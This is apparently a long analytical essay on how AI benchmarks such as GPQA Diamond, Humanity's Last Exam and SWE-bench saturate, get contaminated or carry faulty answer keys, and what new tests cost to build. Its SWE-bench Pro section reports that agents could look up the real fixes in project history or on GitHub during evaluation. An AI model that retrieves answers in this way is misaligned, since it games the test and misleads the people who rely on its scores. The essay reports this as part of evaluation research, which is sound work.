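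A test can look unsaturated only because nobody has run the newest models on it. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that many leaderboards are out of date, and an old leaderboard still shows the gaps between older models. Updating tests regularly, as they advise, is a sensible defence against memorisation, but LiveBench's index shows that new questions of the same kind may not separate the models.

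### GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam

Two well-known tests show how quickly a difficult exam can become less useful. The scores below come from Akhtar and colleagues and from several outlets that collect or report published results: AI Stats, There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*, Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the University of Sydney (2026) and the software company Vellum. Each date is when the test launched or the model was released. The scores for Humanity's Last Exam are for models without tools such as web search.

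| Test | Date | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | GPT-4 | 38.8% | Akhtar and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond | July 2025 | Grok 4 | 87.7% | Akhtar and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9% | AI Stats |
| GPQA Diamond | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 94.4% | There's An AI For That |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Best at launch | 8.3% | Live Science |
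| Humanity's Last Exam | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | University of Sydney |
| Humanity's Last Exam | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | Vellum |
| Humanity's Last Exam | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | Vellum |

GPQA Diamond separated the best models for a little over two years. By late April 2026 the five best, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored between 93.6% and 94.4%, a gap of less than two questions. The index is about 0.99 with the default setting and 0.89 with every item counted, so the choice of m hardly matters here. In late 2025 that choice still mattered a great deal, with an index of 0.88 by one method and 0.16 by the other. GPT-5.6 scored 94.1% in August, which was not a record.

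Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be much harder than GPQA Diamond, and the best model at launch scored 30 points lower on it than GPT-4 had on GPQA Diamond. But models then gained 53 points in 20 months, while the same gain on GPQA Diamond took 24. Percentage points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, especially since a model can score 25% on GPQA's four-option questions by guessing. Still, the extra difficulty kept scores low for less time than the exam's name implied.

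Progress on Humanity's Last Exam has been less steady for models with tools. Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with tools in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% five months later. In Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 1.4 points with tools, or about one standard error if Anthropic used all 2,500 questions. Without tools the gap is 4.3 points, or about three standard errors. The scores with tools look more like stagnation than saturation, unless errors in the answer key keep the highest achievable score far below 100%.

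Differences in test procedure often affect scores more than differences between leading models do. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives Fable 5 a score of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, although the model refused to answer 9% of the questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measured 55.5% on the 2,158 questions without images, with Claude Opus 4.8 answering when Fable 5's safeguards intervened. Anthropic reported 57.8% without tools and 63.8% with them. These four scores for the same model span almost 11 points.

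Artificial Analysis has since stopped using GPQA Diamond and the full Humanity's Last Exam to rank the newest models. In June 2026, it still included GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam in its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page on a model from November, lists nine tests in the index, including one called HLE-Diamond but neither GPQA Diamond nor the full Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 on HLE-Diamond. Results on this newer test can't extend the older exam's score history.

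### Success or lost influence

Saturation can be a sign of success if a benchmark was written to make developers work on a particular task. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is valid, near-perfect scores mean that models have mastered the task.

The University of Sydney article is more critical of Humanity's Last Exam. It argues that rising scores show only that models have become better at the kinds of questions in the exam, which developers now optimise for. That was a reasonable warning in January 2026, but the article gives little evidence that the progress was so narrow, and models have since done original science. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two models solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Scientific ability evidently improved along with exam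 scores, although this doesn't show that the exams caused the improvement.

Mathematics offers a similar example. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026, while Fable 5 reached 88%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% and presented saturating the test as an achievement. The model had already helped solve long-standing open problems, so the score would be hard to dismiss as a trick.

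OpenAI also announced that GPT-6 Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, with a score of 99.9%. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported that the organisation behind the test had recorded 99.9% with a "provider adapter" but only 62.7% with its standard scaffold. The test may be saturated for developers who can build better software around their models but still be informative about models run in the standard set-up.

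A saturated test loses most of its influence, even when the high scores reflect real mastery. A developer with 94% on GPQA Diamond can gain at most six points, and customers won't notice one more correct answer. The benchmark's creators then have to write a successor, which costs more when few people can write hard enough questions, or let someone else choose the next target, as happened when OpenAI wrote FrontierScience after GPQA became too easy.

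A shorter life also reduces a benchmark's influence more than proportionally, because developers take time to notice a new test. Devin, for example, appeared five months after SWE-bench. If a benchmark lasts 24 months and goes unnoticed for the first five, developers have 19 months to respond to it. If it lasts only nine months, they have four. Shortening its life by 62% therefore shortens the time in which it can influence developers by 79%.

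It isn't clear that benchmarks in general saturate faster than they used to. Models passed the human baseline on GLUE in 2019, little more than a year after its release, and GPQA Diamond lasted longer. FrontierMath's hardest tier is stronger evidence of faster saturation, since scores on its problems, which were meant for professional mathematicians, rose from under 10% to 98% within a year. A new university-built test of knowledge or mathematics will probably separate the best models for two years at most, and possibly for only a few months.

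### Finding differences that averages hide

The usual way to separate models again is to write harder questions. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model score 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, an older materials science test that is too easy to show the difference in their abilities. Their scores are 18.7 points apart on *FrontierMat* (2026), a harder test in the same field.

More detailed scoring can also help separate the best models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave seven models about 100 programming tasks, ran each task five times and awarded partial credit. Of the 699 model-task combinations, only 26 earned full credit on every run and 14 earned nothing on any run. The two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks. Opus did better on eight of these and Astra on six, so much of the difference would cancel out in an overall average.

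A third approach is to test whether a model is right every time. Suppose two models both score 94% on a test. One always fails the same 6% of the items, while the other can solve all of them but makes a random slip 6% of the time. If a model has to answer an item correctly in four separate runs to earn the point, the first still scores 94% and the second drops to 78%. Repeating the test can separate models with the same average, but only if one model's errors are more consistent than the other's.

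*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two kinds of reliability from psychological testing. Test-retest reliability is how consistently a model answers the same prompt when it is repeated. Parallel-forms reliability is how consistently it answers versions of the prompt that differ only in irrelevant details. A model might be consistent on one wording and fail on another.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test by Google researchers, combines both ideas. It has 544 simple prompts, some with images, covering 20 basic skills such as counting objects and following instructions. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

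The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. On a lenient measure that gives a model four chances, all five scored 100%. But when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variations in a family, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best.

The stricter rule spread the five models over about 12 points instead of two, but much of that increase is noise because the strict score is based on 136 families and the ordinary one on 544 prompts. Measured in standard errors, the gap between first and fifth grew from roughly 1.9 to 2.9. With the default settings of Akhtar and colleagues, the saturation index falls from about 0.85 to 0.48. The rule does help separate the leading models, but much less than the sixfold increase in the gap suggests.

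GPT-6.2 Astra failed to be fully consistent in 7.6% of the families, but at least 96% of its individual answers were right. Faisal misreads the first figure in writing that even the best model fails nearly 8% of the time. Neither figure estimates how often models fail at simple tasks in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for failures. At least one of five models from early 2026 had to answer each original question wrongly at least once in four attempts, and reviewers had to agree that a wrong answer would be surprising.

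A test of consistency on easy questions cannot replace GPQA Diamond, because it measures something else. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, so a model could improve its score a great deal through better perception, without any gain in scientific knowledge. A measure of consistency may be more useful to a company deciding whether to let a model process invoices unsupervised.

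A test can become saturated even if its questions are easy for people and initially hard for models. SimpleBench asks trick questions and questions about everyday situations. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. SimpleBench previously stated that people outperformed every model tested, but that sentence is now crossed out.

Google kept about 80% of its prompts private. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it also launched a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that leading models still fail. University groups could apply the stricter scoring rule to their existing tests without writing new questions, though running every item several times would cost more. The rule would help most on tests where models make random mistakes. If the models all fail the same few questions,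 the groups would still need to write harder ones.

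## Contamination, faulty tests and the retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Writing harder questions doesn't help if the answer key is wrong or models have already seen it. SWE-bench Verified had both problems. When its best score began to rise more slowly, OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the test. On 23 February 2026, it published an audit attributing them largely to the test and advised other developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

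### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI's o3 model attempted the 500 items in 64 separate runs. The company then picked out the 138 items, or 27.6%, that o3 had not solved consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- 35.5% had tests that insisted on particular details of the code, so many correct solutions would fail.
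- 18.8% had tests for features that the issue did not mention.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The item pylint-4551 has the first kind of fault. Pylint checks Python code and comes with a program that draws diagrams of the code's structure. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show the type of each value, such as text or a number, when the programmer has specified it. The original solution did part of this work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name. If a model writes an equally good function with a different name, the tests stop with an error before they check any diagram.

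SWE-bench's creators tried to remove items like this one in 2023, and OpenAI's reviewers looked for them again in 2024, but both missed it.

An item from SymPy, the mathematics program, has tests that cover more than the reported issue. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The issue is that it misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The pull request that fixed this also addressed two other issues, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the reported problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

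The 59.4% applies only to the items that o3 did not solve consistently. The model did solve the other 362 consistently, so their tests are possible to pass, but those tests could still be too lenient. An audit of items that a model fails would miss most overly lenient tests, because they make an item easier to solve.

### Fixes that models remembered

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one Django item require a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the setting in its written reasoning and recalled roughly which version of Django introduced it.

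To find out how common contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the real solution and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal it, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much specific detail each reply contained. In the most serious cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the solution itself.

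All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the issue, for some items. Gemini reproduced a Django fix, including the line numbers, from only the item's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code.

This is convincing evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the items. That could happen without any cheating, because the fixes are part of public software that developers already use as training data. But OpenAI does not say how many items each model had memorized, so the check can't show how much of a score came from memorization. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve items that had been in their training data. Some of that difference might have another cause, since bugs that are widely discussed online may also be easier to fix.

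### Scores above 84%

Of the 138 items audited, 59.4%, or about 82, were faulty. At least 16.4% of the test's 500 items are therefore faulty. If no model could solve any of these fairly, the highest fair score would be roughly 83.6%.

Anthropic has since reported much higher scores, each averaged over five trials. The last column of this table shows the fewest faulty items the model can have solved, calculated by assuming that it solved every sound item.

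| Model | Score on Verified | Items failed, on average | Faulty items solved, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 57 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 30.5 | 51.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 25 | 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 22.5 | 59.5 |

Mythos 5 must therefore have passed the tests on almost three quarters of the faulty items. These results surprised people who had followed the test closely. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had assumed that the highest achievable score on Verified was well below 100%, and had not been sure 93.9% was possible.

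Memorisation is one possible explanation for Mythos Preview's improvement on SWE-bench, and Anthropic screened the model's solutions for it. According to an outside summary of the results, a Claude model estimated the probability that each solution was memorised. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. According to *Section 6*, a page of notes by the same summariser, Mythos Preview's improvement held up however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspicious solutions.

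That makes wholesale copying an unlikely explanation for the improvement. The screen is less suited to detecting a model that has memorized one small fact. If a model has memorized only that Django has a setting called `edit_only` and writes the rest of the solution itself, very little of its code will look copied, but that name may decide whether it passes.

Another explanation is that many of the faulty items were solvable. OpenAI called them "extremely difficult or impossible", and it had selected items that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs, which can include items that o3 solved in most of those runs. A model can also pass by guessing well. The pylint tests load `get_annotation` together with a function called `get_visibility`, so a model that follows the project's naming habits has a fair chance of choosing the right name. Guessing what a project's programmers would have done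 is a useful skill, and newer models are probably better at it. Practice on thousands of similar tasks should also help, because a model can learn from them what hidden tests usually check.

The reviewers may also have been too strict, as OpenAI thought they probably were in 2024. A breakdown of the newer models' results on the 82 items would help settle this, but nobody has published one. If Mythos 5 passed most of the items with arbitrary names but few of those that test for unrelated features, guessing would explain its results better than memory.

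Models have become much better at programming since February, as their scores on newer tests show. But Verified can no longer measure how much they have improved. When a model gains five points on it, the developer can't easily tell whether the model has become better at programming, at guessing the names the tests require, or at recalling Django's past code changes.

### Keeping answers out of a model's memory

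Benchmark authors have several defences against contamination, and each deals with only part of the problem.

One way to limit contamination is to date the questions. Jain and colleagues recorded when each contest problem in LiveCodeBench first appeared, so testers can count only the problems published after a model's training data ends. Dates can also expose contamination, because a model that does much better on older problems has probably seen some of them. Anthropic used the same idea when it tested Mythos 5 on the 71 ArxivMath problems from March and April 2026. ArxivMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems, and its maintainers add more from new papers every month.

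The protection lasts only until developers train their next model on newer text. It also leaves testers with few questions. Mythos 5 scored 78.5% on the 71 problems and GPT-5.5 scored 71.5%, but each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so a different choice of months could easily have reversed their order.

Private test sets keep the questions off the internet. If authors also publish a similar public set, they can compare a model's results on the two. On a benchmark of legal work, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.6% on the public tasks and 10.4% on tasks that the legal AI company Harvey kept private. A model that had memorised the public tasks should have scored higher on them.

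Outsiders can't check a private test, so users have to trust the owner's quality control, and the owner may be a company with an interest in the results. People found the faults in SWE-bench Verified partly because anyone could read its items. A developer that runs its own model on a private test can also see the questions, unless the owner prevents it.

A marker string, often called a canary string, is a long random sequence of characters that authors put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the sequence and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the sequence, the developer evidently didn't do this. Adding a marker takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers cooperate and if people who copy the questions copy the marker too. It would have done little for SWE-bench, because the answers were already in the public code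 of Django and the other projects, which had no marker. OpenAI recommends markers and also suggests protecting benchmark files with a password.

Newly written tasks offer the best protection against memorised answers, at least until someone publishes them. For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals write new tasks in private and had trained reviewers grade the solutions. Tests made this way cannot use the ready-made material that kept SWE-bench cheap to build.

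Models that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks web addresses that match any of more than 40 patterns. These cover the exam's own website, several homework-help sites and some social media posts, which suggests how far the questions have spread. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also had another Claude model review the attempts, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had got it from a page about the exam.

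Filtering can't remove what a model already knows. BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure facts online, has leaked onto the web in ways that Anthropic could not fully trace. To estimate how much Mythos Preview had memorised, Anthropic ran it on the test without web search or extended reasoning. The model got 24.0% right, compared with its normal score of 86.9%. Some of those correct answers came from long, genuine deductions, so Anthropic considers 15.1%, the score when only short replies are counted, a better upper limit on memorisation.

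Contamination can also lead developers to drop a test before it saturates. According to *Section 6*, Anthropic left MMMU-Pro out of the Mythos Preview results because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination. MMMU-Pro was one of the few tests with university roots that leading developers still reported in early 2026.

### Wrong answers in other benchmarks

Tests that ask for a short answer avoid the problem of hidden function names, but their reference answers can be wrong. In July 2025, FutureHouse estimated that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. The exam's organisers responded with an expert review of that part of the test and put the share of disputed answers at about 18%.

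The two figures differ partly because experts disagree about what counts as an error, especially when a question has a defensible answer under one reading but not another. Even the lower figure is a serious problem for an exam meant to measure expert knowledge. If the answer key is wrong on 18% of the questions, a chemist who answered all of them correctly would score about 82%, lower than a model that had memorised the key. The estimates are weak evidence about mathematics, the exam's largest subject, where answers are usually easier to verify.

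The automated audit by Wang and colleagues provides the broadest evidence, covering 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. One AI agent collected each task's instructions, files and scoring rules. A second looked for faults and rated them "major" if they made the task unsolvable. The audit found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%.

| Field | Tasks with a major fault |
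|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 38.4% |
| Science | 25.7% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 13.2% |

Most of the major faults in mathematics benchmarks were unclear questions, while just over half of those in safety benchmarks involved the scoring, which often relies on another language model's judgement. Faulty scoring is a problem for academics who want to influence developers' work on safety, where there is little commercial demand, because a developer that trains towards a badly scored test may not make its model any safer.

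Because an AI auditor makes mistakes, Wang and colleagues compared its findings with repairs that people had made independently. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had proposed changes to 22 of its 89 tasks. The auditor found 14 of the 21 faults behind the more substantial changes, or 67%, and 58% of its findings matched one of those faults. If those rates held everywhere, its false alarms would nearly offset the faults it missed, and the true share of tasks with major faults would be about 22%. This is only a rough check, because the maintainers' list was incomplete and the comparison used a different model and gave the auditor records of earlier attempts.

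The auditor also flagged both of OpenAI's examples from SWE-bench Verified, without searching the web or the projects' histories. When Wang and colleagues left out the faulty tasks, the average score on Verified rose by 9.9% and the models' ranking changed.

### The short reign of SWE-bench Pro

Nobody has the formal authority to retire a benchmark. Verified's items are still online, and Anthropic was still reporting scores on it in June 2026, four months after OpenAI had told everyone to stop. But OpenAI was a prominent user of Verified and had helped create it, so its withdrawal was influential. So was its recommendation to use SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, instead.

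SWE-bench Pro follows the Princeton group's design but has larger tasks and covers Go, TypeScript and JavaScript as well as Python. Its public part contains 731 tasks. OpenAI recommended it mainly because it showed less contamination. The same questioning method had found fewer and milder cases of memorization, and no model could recite a complete fix.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a critique published the next day, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen items, done with Claude, which found that many of their tests were too lenient. One item requires that people be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. Another item fails models that follow its instructions, because its tests require a wrong answer. The original programmer had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" do the same as "is one of", and the benchmark copied the tests from before anyone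 corrected this.

The Center for AI Safety adopted the test anyway for its public dashboard. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the organisation ran every model with the same simple scaffold, and this changed the order of the leaders:

| Model | Score with the shared scaffold | Score its developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 53.4% |

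OpenAI's model looked better in the developers' own figures but worse on the dashboard. CAIS also found that agents could look up the real fix in a project's history or on GitHub. It hid the history and blocked GitHub, but warned that official copies of the test might still allow such lookups.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious items. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and classed 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the test. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test was broken and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

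Here too, the best model, Claude Mythos 5, scored 80.3%, which is higher than the faulty items should allow. Some of these items have lenient tests, which raise scores. The engineers gave this as the most common fault for 9.4% of items, and the agents gave it for 4.1%. Subtracting these leaves roughly 23% to 25% of items that would be unfairly hard, so the ceiling would be about 75% to 77%. The blog post *How good is Mythos?* had already raised the possibility of memorisation when Mythos Preview scored unusually well on the test.

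OpenAI could have avoided the reversal by checking the test's quality before recommending it, as one blogger had done in a day. Both audits also came late, when models were already scoring about 80%. Faulty items have little visible effect on scores while models still fail most of the sound ones. By the time faulty items cause most of the remaining failures, developers may have spent a year trying to raise the score.

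### Who built the successors

Several tests are now candidates to replace SWE-bench Verified. Their scores date from different months and follow different scoring rules, so they cannot be compared with one another.

| Test | Builder | Tasks | A leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Scale AI | 731 public | 80.3% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Stanford, Laude Institute | 89 | 88.0% (Claude Mythos 5) |
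| ProgramBench | Meta, Stanford, Harvard | 200 | 84–93% of hidden tests (Claude Mythos 5) |
| DeepSWE | Datacurve | 113 | 70% (GPT-5.5) |
| ITBench-AA | IBM, Artificial Analysis | 59 | 46.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | Private | 45.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Real-SWE | Specific Labs | 10 | 38.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

University researchers helped build two of the seven, and no university built one alone. Companies have an advantage because they can pay experienced programmers to write new tasks, which OpenAI called for after its second audit.

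DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, was the first benchmark to replace SWE-bench Pro in influential model rankings. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis switched to it for two of its rankings. People wrote DeepSWE's problems and tests from scratch for real software projects, and a typical solution needs about five and a half times as much code as one for SWE-bench Pro. Artificial Analysis also co-wrote ITBench-AA, in which models diagnose failures in computer systems, so the company both builds benchmarks and affects which ones are influential.

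FrontierCode comes from Cognition, whose agent Devin had made SWE-bench famous. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers checked their own tests by trying to get a deliberately bad solution to pass and a good but unusual one to fail. Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't verify its claim that its scoring makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-bench Pro's. The company also sells a coding agent that competes with some of those it ranks.

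For version 2.0, Cognition also examined the original human solutions and changed the reference solution in 80% of the tasks, citing subtle problems in the originals (*FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026). This casts doubt on SWE-bench's founding assumption that a merged pull request can serve as a reliable answer key.

FrontierCode also makes it harder to say what a faulty test is. OpenAI counts an unstated requirement as a fault if a model could not reasonably infer it. Cognition wants models to infer unstated requirements, because good programmers do. In one task, a model has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output was identical, but Lu and colleagues failed the solution because it could break if someone later changed the function. Many maintainers would probably agree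 with them, though a strict reviewer on OpenAI's audit might have called the requirement arbitrary.

Specific Labs took its tasks from private code licensed from companies, which makes memorised fixes very unlikely. But *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents only ten tasks, so a model's score depends heavily on which ten Specific Labs chose.

ProgramBench also has faults. Anthropic leaves out 34 of ProgramBench's 200 tasks because, in each of those, the original program that models are supposed to imitate passes less than 90% of the hidden tests.

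Of the university-backed tests, Terminal-Bench has kept its place in model announcements the longest. Its team at Stanford and the Laude Institute fixed faulty tasks in version 2, released the repaired test as version 2.1, and has continued to publish new versions. OpenAI listed Terminal-Bench 4.0 among the handful of tests at the top of its GPT-6 Astra launch announcement in September 2026, seven months after it retired SWE-bench Verified.

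## What it costs to write the questions and run the tests

University groups helped build only two of the seven candidates to succeed SWE-bench Verified, probably in part because of labour costs. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task in Cognition's FrontierCode, or more than $2,400 at an assumed $60 an hour. SWE-bench avoided this expense by using repairs that programmers had already made. A group without such material has to pay experts or persuade them to volunteer.

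### The labour behind four tests

GPQA's questions were expensive to check. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts wrote 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two other experts answered each question, and skilled people from other fields tried it with unrestricted web access. These non-experts spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right. If three of them tried each question, they worked about 670 hours, which would cost about $40,000 at $60 an hour. GPQA Diamond includes only the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

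Greg Burnham thinks the expense was worthwhile. He points out on Epoch AI's podcast that OpenAI's o1 immediately saturated some supposedly hard mathematics tests, while GPQA lasted another year.

Humanity's Last Exam relied on prizes and academic credit to attract contributors. Phan and colleagues offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, or $500,000 in all. That is an average of $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, but for most questions the writer was offered only co-authorship. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed. A little-known university group offering the same terms would probably have attracted fewer contributors.

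The organisers discarded far more material than they kept:

1. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1, could not answer.
2. About 13,000 questions, or 19% of the attempts, defeated the models and went to human reviewers.
3. The public exam contains 2,500 questions, which is 19% of those reviewed and 3.6% of the attempts.

The true acceptance rate is somewhat higher than 3.6%, because contributors could reword a question and try again, and the organisers also kept a private set of questions.

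In the first round, each question received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees, but reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Checking all 13,000 questions for an hour each, at $60 an hour, would have cost $780,000, more than the prize pool. The organisers later did some of this checking by paying for reports of errors and recruiting students to solve a sample of questions in full. After two audits of 200 questions each, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers.

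The best public evidence of what FrontierMath cost is a pair of job advertisements. A commenter on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* found that Epoch AI had offered $300 to $1,000 per problem and roughly $100,000 for seven months of a project leader's time. The commenter estimated a total of $400,000 to $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems. OpenAI commissioned only 300, which would reduce the lower estimate to about $190,000, or more than $600 per problem.

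OpenAI's GDPval probably took the most labour per item. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the average task would take a professional about seven hours. OpenAI recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience, who had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Each task then went through an average of five human reviews, or about 6,600 in total. OpenAI says it paid these experts well.

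Grading GDPval is expensive too. OpenAI had each model attempt 220 of the tasks three times, and three professionals compared each attempt with a human expert's work. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, and the average comparison took over an hour. If the graders did each one separately at $60 an hour, testing one model cost about $119,000. OpenAI also built an automatic grader, which agrees with human graders 66% of the time, while two human graders agree with each other 71% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for human graders. A university group that needs human graders has to pay them again for every new model.

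### Why harder questions cost more

As models improve, authors have to throw away more of what they write. If it costs w dollars to write a question and a share f of the questions defeat current models, each usable item costs

w / f

Suppose a question costs $300. If the models fail half of the questions, each usable item costs $600. If they fail only one in twenty, each usable item costs $6,000, and a 500-item test costs $3 million. This would use up all the money Snorkel AI has committed to its benchmark grants. In the leverage formula, the tenfold rise in C cuts leverage to a tenth.

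The formula leaves out faulty answer keys, which become a bigger problem as f falls. A model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key appears to fail, so the question passes the filter. Suppose 3 of every 100 questions have a wrong key. Those three make up 6% of the test if 50 questions pass the filter, but 60% if only five do. In the second case, the group has spent $30,000 on two sound questions, or $15,000 each, and still has to identify them.

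Humanity's Last Exam shows how serious this could be. Claude Fable 5.1 answers about 61% of its 2,500 questions correctly without tools, so filtering out those questions would leave fewer than 1,000. If the model fails all of the roughly 385 questions whose answers experts dispute, they would make up 39% of the remaining set. The true share is probably lower, because a disputed answer isn't always wrong and the model may give the same answer as the key. But a group that reuses old questions this way would have to check the remaining ones much more carefully than the original set.

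Some test material also has to be bought. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models and was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Canal explains that the models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp would need to buy information about these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 40, the number of items in Cybench, would cost $2 million to $4 million.

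Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, is not very worried about rising costs. Adamczewski expects the value of a good test to rise too, because knowing what AI can do will become more important. Burnham suggests comparing the total benchmarking budget with AI companies' revenue. $3 million is very little by that standard, but professors' grants don't grow with those companies' revenue.

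Burnham's advice to publish a few tasks early is more useful to a small group. In the invented example, 20 trial questions cost $6,000. If the models fail ten of them, the group can afford the full test, but if they fail only one, the group can choose another topic before spending much.

### What OpenAI bought with FrontierMath

A group can also ask a developer for money. Epoch AI approached several potential funders for FrontierMath and reached an agreement with OpenAI, after the investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. It can see all the problems and solutions, except 50 solutions that Epoch AI holds back. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

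Another commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that this access lets OpenAI use the scores while developing a model. A rival that has to wait for Epoch AI to test its finished model gets a single score, too late to change the model. As with FrontierScience, any effect on OpenAI's work is weak evidence of outside influence, because OpenAI itself ordered the test.

The agreement also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before naming it as the funder. Epoch AI asked before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December. It then disclosed the funding but still didn't explain who owned the problems. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss the problems by email. Many didn't know that an AI company would receive their work. The contract allowed Epoch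 AI to tell them that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI told only some of them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu, who admitted in his reply that the organisation "should have pushed harder" for openness. He pointed to the verbal agreement not to train on the problems and to the set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see. But Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that this set was still being developed. Nobody had yet used it to check o3's score, so it could only safeguard later results.

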